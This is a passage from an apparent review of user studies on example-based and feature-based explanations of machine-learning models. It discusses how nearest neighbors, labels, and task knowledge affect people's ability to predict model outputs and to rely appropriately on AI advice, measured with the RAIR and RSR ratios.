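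Without explanations, 76 participants behaved much like someone who projects their own judgment onto the classifier. They predicted 85.3 percent of its correct outputs but only 32.5 percent of its errors, and their predictions matched its outputs 49.8 percent of the time overall. Another 66 participants, who saw helpful examples together with saliency maps, predicted 78.9 percent of the correct outputs and 44.0 percent of the errors, and their predictions matched 55.0 percent of the time overall.

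Overall agreement rose because the model was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. If the same rates held for a model that is right 90 percent of the time, overall agreement would fall from about 80 percent to about 75 percent. It would rise only for a model that is right less than about 64 percent of the time. An overseer might still accept lower overall agreement in exchange for foreseeing more errors, since foreseeing an error is usually more useful to her than foreseeing a correct output.

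Examples probably did little to help participants catch the errors. When Yang and colleagues analyzed saliency maps and examples separately, saliency maps made people better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct outputs, while examples had no significant effect on either. That comparison pooled helpful sets of examples with random ones, so misleading examples may have canceled out some benefit. Participants did predict the classifier's outputs better with helpful sets than with random ones when it was right, but the difference was not significant when it was wrong.

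Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, again when the classifier was right. A person who cannot tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier can learn the difference from four pictures, and may then assume that the classifier can also tell them apart. In the notation used earlier, she has learned f, the right answer, and uses it to predict g, the model's answer. This fails when the model makes a mistake, which is when an overseer most needs to predict its answer. The maps, by contrast, could show that the classifier was looking at the wrong part of the photograph, such as the weathervane on the barn.

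The test was also flawed because the method picked images that pointed toward the classifier's answer, which participants had to predict. Choosing the category whose examples looked most like the photograph therefore meant following a hint. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in their forward test by explaining different cases from the ones they tested. Even with the hints, participants agreed with the classifier only slightly more often than if they had flipped coins.

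### Neighbors can change what people see

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, showed people nearest neighbors rather than examples chosen to teach. Their 149 online participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs and predicted whether a classifier would label each one as about baseball. After each prediction, they learned the classifier's label. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbors, measured on a two-dimensional map of the classifier's internal representation.

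In the final block, the group with neighbors predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, and the group without neighbors predicted 12.8. The difference was highly significant, but the classifier was right on 14 photographs in each block, so someone who always predicted that it would be right could score 14 without learning anything about it. The group without neighbors scored below 14, presumably because people tried to guess which photographs the classifier would get wrong and often guessed wrong.

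People seem to have treated the neighbors as votes. Compared with the control group, they did better on photographs whose neighbors mostly belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse on photographs where few did. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately included many photographs with neighbors from the other class, so this strategy did not always work well.

The neighbors also changed people's own answers. Before each prediction, participants said whether they themselves thought the photograph was about baseball. The control group was right about 98 percent of the time throughout. The other group's accuracy fell from 98.9 percent to 92.4 and 93.4 percent once the neighbors appeared. For one photograph, only 56 percent of that group answered correctly, compared with 99 percent of the control group.

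This is a serious problem for an overseer, who needs her own judgment of the case to notice that the model is wrong. Recognizing baseball is among the easiest of such judgments. A loan officer looking at four defaulters who resemble Robert has a much weaker independent opinion to rely on. She might become better at predicting the model but worse at correcting it.

### Feeling informed without predicting better

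The remaining comparisons are less favorable to examples or are inconclusive. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online participants which of four scene types a model would assign to a photograph. One group's explanation consisted of ten images that the model had put in a given class, and this group chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time. The other groups were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 objects, each counting for or against a class, and ticked those present in the photograph. They chose correctly between 63.2 and 64.8 percent of the time.

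These scores are not quite comparable. For the groups with object lists, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the prediction from the boxes people ticked, whereas the example group chose an answer directly. The researchers also used only photographs for which the object-based explanation, applied correctly, gave the model's output. No group predicted without an explanation, so the 60 percent score may reflect little more than people's ability to recognize common scenes. The examples were quicker to use, with a median time of 11.6 seconds per photograph, compared with 17.4 seconds for 8 objects and 46.2 seconds for 32.

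*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) did include a condition without explanations. The researchers asked 114 online participants to imagine buying a house with the help of a model that classed houses as low or high in value, and kept the 86 who passed attention checks. Participants saw forty houses with the model's outputs. Depending on the condition, they also saw bars showing the importance of each feature, a table of similar houses, both, or neither. The table listed five similar houses from the predicted class and five from the other class. The measure of similarity gave more weight to the features the model relied on for houses like the one shown. The researchers then tested what participants had learned by asking them to predict the model's output for another, similar house.

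| Display | Average prediction score | "Sufficient information" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.40 | 3.43 |
| Feature importance | 7.20 | 3.76 |
| Examples | 8.83 | 4.02 |
| Examples and feature importance | 8.56 | 4.10 |

People felt significantly better informed with examples than without an explanation, but their predictions were not significantly better or worse. With feature importance, they also felt better informed but predicted significantly worse than with no explanation. Some said they could not tell from the bars what change in a feature would alter the output, which they needed to know to predict the output for a slightly different house. With examples, they liked comparing similar houses of different value, although some found the tables overwhelming.

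Adhikari and colleagues suspect that their test was too simple to show a benefit. This is plausible because people already scored 8.40 without help, and the highest possible score was 10 if the forty houses were split evenly among the four displays. The study is therefore weak evidence that examples are useless for prediction, but stronger evidence that people can feel more informed without predicting better.

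Comparing examples also leaves a lot of work to the reader. An officer looking at Robert and James has to decide how much James's larger remaining debt should affect the model's output. Real estate appraisers calculate such adjustments explicitly. Suppose a similar house sold for $400,000, but the house being appraised is 1,500 square feet larger and two grades lower in build quality. At $70,000 per thousand square feet and $30,000 per grade, the appraiser adds $105,000 and subtracts $60,000 to get $445,000.

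Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to examples in *Comparables XAI*. A model's estimates rarely change at a constant rate, so their display moves from the past case to the current one in stages, changing one attribute at a time and following the model's estimates. In their user study, people were more accurate with these staged adjustments than with unadjusted examples, adjustments at constant rates, or a straight-line formula fitted to the examples.

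However, the final stage has the same attributes as the current case, so the display nearly reveals the model's estimate, and people could predict it well by reading off the last number. The adjustments may be more useful to an overseer who already has the output and wants to see which differences between the cases account for it.

### Judging a language model by its answers

People rarely see neighbors or prototypes from a language model's training data. They see its answers, and decide from those what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this kind of generalization. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. If b(x) is the first estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is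 the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′, the change is

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The study collected 18,972 such responses, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from mathematics and law to reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, Δ was zero, because people did not consider one answer relevant to the other. When people did change their estimates, the changes were consistent, and BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict from the text of the two questions whether an answer to one would change people's estimates for the other.

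This way of generalizing resembles how people judge each other's expertise. If someone can solve college physics problems, we can reasonably trust her with elementary mathematics. A language model's abilities may not follow that pattern, so a stronger model can sometimes give people worse results. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands what the arithmetic model can do asks it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. She sees the better model solve a hard calculus problem and starts using it for all her mathematics. If a third of her questions involve single-variable calculus, a third of the answers are wrong.

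Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real models. Where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction made people overconfident in the model. This is a slightly different kind of belief projection: people assume that if a model can do one task, it can also do whatever is easy for a person who can do that task.

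The models in that comparison are now more than two years old, and newer models' failures may be easier or harder for people to predict. Participants also saw only one answer at a time, so the study does not show whether an overseer would judge better after seeing a dozen answers, or a few chosen to show the limits of the model's abilities. The study also concerns predicting whether the model will be right, which is very different from predicting what it will say when a question has many possible wrong answers.

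### Models in place of human participants

For their finding about more capable models, Vafa and colleagues used their trained predictor of human beliefs to work out which questions people would ask, instead of watching people use the models. Newer studies go further and give the whole prediction test to a language model, which is cheaper than recruiting people and much easier to repeat.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested whether explanations help GPT-5-mini predict the answers of smaller language models. GPT-5-mini received a smaller model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions and three smaller models, including the step-by-step reasoning that the smaller model wrote before its answer raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming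 the sentence that had most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, and naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

Much of that gain was not specific to the model being predicted. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning mostly conveyed what the passage said, which helps predict the answers of any competent model. The terrier examples probably worked the same way, by teaching people the task. The reasoning study did not test example-based explanations or establish how closely its results would match those of human participants.

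Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give reasons for doubt in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked four language models with up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so a language model that always gave the right answer would score 0.5. On several data sets, the language models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without any of the classifier's outputs. To score 0.7, a language model must match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct output. Many of the same texts evidently misled both the language models and the classifiers.

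Adding past cases with the classifier's outputs, or explanations of those outputs, changed few predictions. Explanations usually brought small gains, which were clearest on hard distinctions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the task themselves and gave their own answer. This looks like belief projection, but a language model's own answer is probably a better guide to another model's errors than a person's answer. Such a test could therefore underestimate how much an explanation would help a person who doesn't share those errors.

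Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", prevents this shortcut but creates another. An "explanation" that only matched names to numbers scored higher than every real concept-based explanation. Past cases would presumably gain the same unfair advantage, since a few biographies of surgeons marked "Class 0" reveal the name. Poché and colleagues recommend including this names-only explanation as a baseline and using more of the classifier's errors as test cases.

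A more direct check is to repeat human studies with language models and compare the results. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) did this in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* for five studies and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They compared only how the models and people ranked the kinds of explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

A positive correlation between the models' ordering of conditions and the human ordering is weak evidence in three of the five studies, because they compared only three conditions and a random order would correlate positively half the time. In one of these studies, which concerned predictions of income from census data, people performed best with similar past cases, and four of the 14 models reproduced the full human order. In a companion task about occupations, the models did so well without explanations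 that explanations could improve their performance only slightly.

In the study closest to a prediction test, people were taught a rule about blood alcohol levels and then given new cases. Those who trained with contrasting cases got 63.6 percent right, compared with 61.4 percent for those who saw causal explanations and 59.0 percent for a control group. Accuracy followed the same order for eight of the 14 models tested. The models were given an artificial version of the task with meaningless feature names, because their training data probably included the real formula.

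Kenny and colleagues compare a language model used to estimate how well people do with different explanations to a badly calibrated thermometer. The thermometer can still tell which of two rooms is warmer, and it is certain to be right if its errors for the two rooms differ by less than the actual temperatures do. Similarly, a model can misjudge how well people do with each kind of explanation and still rank the two correctly if the difference in people's performance is large enough. In Adhikari and colleagues' study, the average scores with examples and without any explanation were only 0.43 points apart. A language model could easily get the order wrong when the gap is that small, so it can help a designer decide which displays to test, but the test still needs people.

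## Deciding when to follow the model

An officer who can already see that the model refuses Robert has to decide whether to go along with it, rather than predict its output. Similar past applicants might help her notice a bad refusal, but they might also make one look well supported.

### Trust, reliance and two ratios

Trust is the officer's belief that the model will help her when she is unsure, while reliance is her behavior when she acts on its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust, and may trust a system just because it agrees with them. Trust also predicts behavior only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they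 agreed with its advice.

The simplest way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people accept wrong outputs (overreliance) and reject right ones (underreliance). But these counts can include mistakes that people would have made anyway. If the officer would have refused Robert without advice, her agreement with the model doesn't show that she relied on it.

Researchers get around this by asking people to answer twice, before and after they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues used the paired answers to define two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

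RAIR = (times a person switches from a wrong answer to correct advice) / (times a person starts wrong and the advice is correct)

RSR = (times a person keeps a right answer against wrong advice) / (times a person starts right and the advice is wrong)

Suppose an officer reviews ten applications, with these invented results:

| Application | Officer's first answer | Model's advice | Officer's final answer |
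|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

On applications 1 to 4, she started wrong and received correct advice. She switched to the correct answer on two, so her RAIR is 2/4, or 50 percent. On applications 5 to 8, she started right and received wrong advice. She kept her answer on three, so her RSR is 3/4, or 75 percent. Applications 9 and 10 count toward neither ratio because she and the model agreed from the start. Her accuracy rose from five out of ten to six out of ten.

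Now suppose an explanation makes her more willing to switch. She accepts the correct advice on application 3, but also the wrong advice on application 7. Her RAIR rises to 75 percent, her RSR falls to 50 percent, and she still gets six out of ten right.

Both ratios are needed to show whether she has become better at telling good advice from bad. RAIR is the rate at which she switches when the advice is right, and 100 minus RSR is the rate at which she switches when it is wrong. The gap between these rates, RAIR + RSR − 100, is 25 points in both versions of the example, so the explanation has changed only her readiness to switch. The gap is zero for someone who always switches, never switches or decides by coin toss. It separates discernment from general readiness to switch in the same way as the signal detection approach that Langer and colleagues recommend.

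### Bird photographs with unlabeled neighbors

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) used these ratios to compare examples with feature scores. The 274 participants were crowd workers, psychology students and other people recruited at a university. For each of 12 bird photographs, they named the species with the help of one reference picture per species, then saw a model's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for seven photographs (58 percent), about the same accuracy as people in a pilot. Participants knew only that the model was about as accurate as an average person.

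One group saw the suggestion without an explanation. A second group also saw SHAP scores for the pixels, and a third saw the photograph's two nearest neighbors among the training images, measured in the network's internal representation. The last group saw those neighbors with SHAP highlighting. Casolin and colleagues left out the neighbors' labels so that the examples would carry no information that the feature scores lacked.

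All figures in the table are percentages, except that the last column is in percentage points.

| Display | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7 | 66.9 | 41.1 | 88.8 | 29.9 |
| Feature scores | 61.4 | 65.5 | 33.1 | 83.7 | 16.8 |
| Examples | 58.1 | 65.4 | 49.0 | 79.3 | 28.3 |
| Examples with feature scores | 57.8 | 63.4 | 50.4 | 72.7 | 23.1 |

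People took more of the correct advice with examples than without an explanation, but also more of the wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points with examples and 7.2 points without an explanation. Examples barely changed how well people told good suggestions from bad ones (last column), which may be why the gains were so similar. Like the explanation in the invented example, they seem to have made people more willing to switch.

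The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the averages. The four groups differed significantly on both ratios, but every significant contrast pools the two groups that saw examples. The pooled groups had a higher RAIR than the group with feature scores (99 percent interval 0.3 to 32.9 points) and a lower RSR than the group without explanations (95 percent interval 1.0 to 24.6 points). Casolin and colleagues report no significant contrast between examples alone and no explanation on either ratio. They also chose their comparisons after seeing the data.

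Each person's ratios also rest on very few decisions. Someone whose first answer is right on 60 percent of the photographs will start out wrong on about three of the seven with correct advice, and right on about three of the five with wrong advice. The difference in RSR between examples and no explanation is therefore about one extra abandoned right answer for every three or four people. Casolin and colleagues also scored anyone with no relevant cases as 50 percent, which pulls the averages toward that value.

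### Why better prediction did not help

In the second part of the experiment, the same people saw four new photographs and had to predict the model's suggestion from the explanation alone. The model's suggestions were right for two photographs and wrong for the other two. In each pair, one photograph had two neighbors of the species the model suggested, and the other had only one.

When the model was wrong and both neighbors matched its suggestion, people who saw examples predicted the suggestion 33.6 points (±21.0) more accurately than people who saw feature scores. When the model was right but only one neighbor matched, examples made people 29.1 points (±23.9) less accurate. Each combination used only one photograph, so some of these effects may come from the particular birds shown.

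People who can predict a model's mistakes may still fail to avoid them, because examples that reveal the model's answer don't necessarily show whether it is right. If the model mistakes a sparrow for a finch, the image's nearest neighbors are probably finches, since neighbors in a network's last layers usually share the class the network predicts. Someone who has to guess the model's suggestion can use those neighbors to infer "finch". In the reliance task, "finch" is already on the screen, and the two finches only repeat it. People may even mistake them for independent support, although the network picked them using the same representation that led it to the wrong answer.

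The neighbors helped people work out g, the model's answer, but not z, whether that answer was wrong. To work out z from g, people also had to know something about f, the right answer. Casolin and colleagues themselves doubt that the prediction test measured understanding, because a person could work out what the model would suggest without knowing why.

### Neighbors with labels

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result for examples. The study's 26 participants, most of whom used machine learning often or were experts in it, either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant first answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's prediction and explained their thinking aloud as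 they decided. Eight cases came with LIME scores and the other eight with the two nearest neighbors from the training data. Each neighbor was shown with its ground-truth label and the model's prediction for it.

The model was right on ten of each person's 16 cases, or 62.5 percent. People judging incomes scored 61.1 percent alone, 60.6 percent with feature scores and 71.1 percent with examples. For biographies, the figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 percent. With examples, people did better than they or the model did alone.

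The main difference was in cases where the model was wrong. Across both tasks, people were right on 44 percent of these cases when they worked alone, 44 percent when they saw examples, and 21 percent when they saw feature scores. Examples therefore led to less overreliance than feature scores, but did not improve on working alone. The experiment did not test predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether examples are better than a prediction alone.

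The two ratios can be calculated from the published counts, although the first answers came from an earlier phase and people may have changed some of them for unrelated reasons. RAIR was 62 percent with examples and 71 percent with feature scores. RSR was 63 percent with examples and 42 percent with feature scores. Examples therefore made people more cautious about switching than feature scores did, the reverse of the result with the birds.

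The ratios also leave out the benefit in cases where a person's first answer and the model's prediction were both wrong. People with examples ended up with the right answer in 10 of 40 such cases, and people with feature scores in 3 of 47.

### What the labels gave away

The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the labels. When a display shows a neighbor's ground-truth label next to the model's prediction for it, the officer can see whether the model was wrong about a similar case. Chen and colleagues counted how often this happened. The table combines their counts for both tasks and covers only the cases where the model was wrong and people saw examples.

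| Model's predictions for the two neighbors | Cases | Person's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27 percent) |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 5 (23 percent) |
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87 percent) |

People usually overrode the model successfully when it had been wrong about both neighbors. In the other 55 cases they were right only 25 percent of the time, close to the 21 percent with feature scores. The advantage of examples seems to have come almost entirely from seeing that the model had misclassified both neighbors. The comparison is imperfect because those cases may have been easier in other ways, and each person contributed several decisions.

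Recordings of participants thinking aloud support this reading. When participants noticed that the model was wrong about both neighbors, most became eager to discredit its prediction and more confident in their own judgment. When it was wrong about only one, they compared the cases more carefully. Some also learned from the neighbors which details mattered. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of the two neighbors, both professors.

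This also fits the theorem in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, described earlier, that an explanation computed from the model alone cannot reveal the model's errors to someone who knows nothing about the task. The ground-truth labels add facts from outside the model. The birds had no labels, so people had to supply those facts themselves.

The signal was unusually reliable, though. In the 130 decisions where the model was right and people saw examples, the model had never misclassified both neighbors. An officer who sees hundreds of applications would sooner or later meet a correct refusal with two misclassified neighbors, and would be wrong to override it. How often that happens depends on the model and the data, and a bank could measure it before showing the neighbors to anyone.

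Labels may also explain the less favorable result in Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), which compared four kinds of explanation with the model's prediction alone. In the study, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Each person made 32 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the model's. According to Casolin and colleagues, feature scores helped people accept the model's correct predictions and reject its incorrect ones, while examples did not.

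According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin chose only neighbors that the model had classified correctly, one from the predicted class and one from another, so participants never saw a similar case that the model had gotten wrong. This explains why examples did badly. It doesn't explain why feature scores did well, since they increased overreliance in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Other evidence shows that people can benefit from neighbors without any such signal. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer and colleagues (2024) had 501 people decide which mushrooms to pick with a classifier's help. Nearest neighbors improved their decisions more than heatmaps or concept-based explanations did. Casolin and colleagues report that the benefit was limited to recognizing wrong advice. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt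 a wrong classification or trust a right one.

A clinical study by Du and colleagues found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted a system's recommendations. Even with equal acceptance rates, people could rely on the system more appropriately with one type of explanation if they accepted more of the correct recommendations and fewer of the incorrect ones.

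### What people already know

If the display doesn't show the model's past errors, people have to compare the neighbors with the current case themselves, and they need to know what to look for. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by asking 320 online participants to decide whether an image classifier's labels were correct. About half saw photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The rest saw photographs of dogs of 120 breeds.

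Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence in that label. Some people also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Two of the heatmaps, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, highlighted the pixels that mattered to the classifier, while the third marked the most noticeable object. The classifier labeled one third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The researchers had made small changes to the pixels in the last third to cause an error.

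| Display, in addition to the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and marked object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three neighbors | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbors than with GradCAM or the marked object, but on dogs they did significantly worse with neighbors than with the confidence score alone. When the classifier labeled a photograph of another bird "lorikeet", the neighbors showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird clearly lacked. A wrongly labeled dog often came with neighbors from a nearly identical breed, and most people couldn't see the difference.

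People did better with neighbors on the dog images when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. Accuracy with neighbors was then 82.9 percent, higher than with any other display. A rule that accepted every label with at least 50 percent confidence scored 81.1 percent. But the classifier labels 71 percent of the dogs correctly and with high confidence, so accepting its labels works well on the full collection. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people accept more labels. As with the birds, some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from people being more willing to agree with the classifier.

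The control group was also unusual because it saw examples too. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the predicted class and three randomly chosen photographs of it that the classifier had labeled correctly and confidently. The control group then saw only the confidence score, so the experiment measures how much three images close to the current case add to three typical ones. On ImageNet, they added about four points. In a smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw neighbors averaged 76.7 percent and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.0 percent.

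How much people know about the task explains part of the disagreement between studies. It fits the contrast between the ImageNet and dog results, and Wang and Yin found that the effects of explanations depended heavily on the task. In their pilot, 83 percent of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. The mushroom result fits less well, because neighboring examples helped there even though few people are likely to know mushrooms better than dogs.

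More knowledge doesn't always protect people either. Casolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than other people when the examples matched a wrong suggestion. In Casolin and colleagues' own data, too, the differences between displays appeared only among people who began at least as accurate as the model. An expert may look closely at the examples, find real similarities and become convinced that a wrong suggestion is right.

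Labels could partly make up for missing knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the five people who were least accurate on their own improved from 43.8 to 52.5 percent accuracy with examples. But people chosen for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have scored 62.5 percent by always agreeing with the model.

### The effort of checking

An explanation can't help an officer who doesn't look at it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the model's answer or accept it, and she weighs the effort of each option against the benefit of being right.

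Suppose one refusal in ten is wrong, and correcting a wrong refusal later takes the officer 30 minutes. If she accepts every refusal, she spends an average of three minutes per refusal on later corrections. An explanation that lets her detect errors reliably in one minute therefore saves her time. If checking takes five minutes, accepting every refusal is faster, and judging each file from scratch takes even longer than checking.

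Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took more work to solve alone, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced this overreliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

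Anyone can check a suggested route through a maze by tracing it, but a suggested decision on a loan application can't be checked so directly. Examples can be easy to read without helping people check the model's answer. Two photographs of finches take only a moment to look at, but they don't show whether the bird in question is a finch. Two neighboring examples that the model got wrong are both easy to notice and useful for checking, which may be why people used them so well.

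Outside the laboratory, people may not look at explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The analysis covers 283 participants, who each judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw feature scores presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

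People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The model agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took only about half as long to give their second answer when the model agreed with their first.

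That is a problem for overseers because, if the officer and the model make the same mistake about Robert, she is least likely to read the explanation that could have corrected both. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment did correct 13 cases in which they and the model had both been wrong, ten of them with examples, but they had to talk through every case.

When participants in Spillner and colleagues' study disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer in 48 percent of cases where it was right and 34 percent of cases where it was wrong, a gap of only 14 points. This gives a RAIR of 48 percent and an RSR of 66 percent. Text explanations mostly persuaded people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7 percent of the time when the model was right and 73.3 percent of the time when it was wrong. They spent longer on the text than others spent on the bar chart or highlighting.

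Effort explains why many explanations have no effect, but paying more attention doesn't guarantee better decisions. Chen and colleagues' participants were paying attention, since they had to think aloud, yet feature scores still halved their accuracy on the model's errors. Some said the highlighted words made them skim the biography instead of reading it. With examples, they could read the biography first and the explanation afterward. This took more work, and eleven participants preferred feature scores, although seven of them did better with examples.

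Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may itself protect them from overreliance. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to abandon it. These experiments had people answer first because RAIR and RSR can't be calculated otherwise, so a bank whose officers see the refusal immediately might get worse results than the experiments suggest.

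### Data and sample size

The type of data doesn't explain why examples helped in some experiments and not in others. Examples worked well with everyday images and mushrooms, worked poorly with dogs in the balanced test, and made no clear difference to accuracy with birds. They worked well with census records in one experiment and badly with criminal records in another. Text may still have some advantage, because a biography can draw attention to details that a table has no column for. Chen and colleagues' participants learned new features from neighboring examples more often with biographies than with income records.

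Sample size doesn't explain why some studies favored examples either. The smallest experiment did, but neighbors also did well among Humer and colleagues' 501 participants and in the ImageNet half of Nguyen and colleagues' study. Sample size matters more for how much weight to put on any one figure. Chen and colleagues had 13 people per task, and compared with working alone, the gain from examples was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and marginal for income (p = 0.07). They warn readers to treat these statistics as exploratory.

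Kenny and colleagues' attempt to reproduce human results with language models adds little support. On their income task, which came from Chen and colleagues' experiment, four of 14 models matched the human order, and random guessing would produce two or three matches.

An explanation can improve people's decisions even if they don't use its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with a model's help. Their decisions improved when they saw two nearest neighbors, LIME heatmaps, or heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting contains no information about whether the model is right. It may have helped by making people follow the model more, which improves decisions whenever the model is more accurate than they are.

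Labels are the best-supported explanation for the conflict. They account for the results on both the bird and income tasks, and the benefit appeared where the labels exposed past errors. Task knowledge has the next best support. But no experiment here tested the effect of labels directly by showing some people labeled neighbors and others the same neighbors without labels. Such a test would also need a group that sees only the model's prediction.

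### Advice from newer models

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and their summary lists both examples and feature scores as having no effect. They cite only three experiments for examples, and a single overall finding doesn't show whether some displays help while others do harm. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and about a third used a simulated AI. Ten calculated RAIR, so results are becoming easier to compare.

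*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no evidence that explanations in ordinary language helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Adding the explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 points in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, which is not a significant difference.

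In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice reported being less willing to rely on the system, while people who used its explanations reported being more willing. The evidence may have made people more critical, or people who were already skeptical may have sought it out.

None of these experiments tested examples from a language model's training data. The two ratios also require an answer that is either right or wrong and a person who either switches or doesn't, so they would be hard to apply to much of what language models write. For example, an officer who asks a language model to summarize Robert's file might keep two paragraphs of the summary, correct a third and not notice that the summary leaves out his car loan.

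## How the choice of examples affects whether people notice errors

Labels can reveal a model's past mistakes only if the display includes cases the model got wrong. Many displays take every example from the class the model predicted, as the bank's demonstration did when it showed Robert alongside three defaulters. Such examples tend to make a wrong prediction look right.

### Why examples from the predicted class reassure people

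*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that mislabels a photograph of a seabird as "Caspian Tern". The usual display shows the most similar Caspian terns in the training data, which look so much like the photographed bird that someone who doesn't know terns has no reason to doubt the label.

As with the sparrow mistaken for a finch, the same internal representation produces both the mistake and the resemblance. Each species has about 30 training photographs, so the search will usually find a good match even when the label is only roughly right.

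A close match supports a label only if the alternatives match less well. Suppose a model labels a photograph "Caspian tern". The nearest Caspian tern example is 3.0 units from the photograph, and the nearest example of a similar species, the elegant tern, is 2.8 units away (invented numbers). Someone who sees both examples has a reason to doubt the label, but the usual display leaves out the elegant tern. The displays in the Bayesian Teaching experiment at least included images from two classes.

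Taesiri and colleagues (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, list the wrong labels that people most often accepted. With one classifier, 13 users accepted "Caspian Tern" for an elegant tern, and 21 accepted "Western Gull" for a California gull. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues cite the same work as finding that people accepted 81.5 percent of the wrong bird labels.

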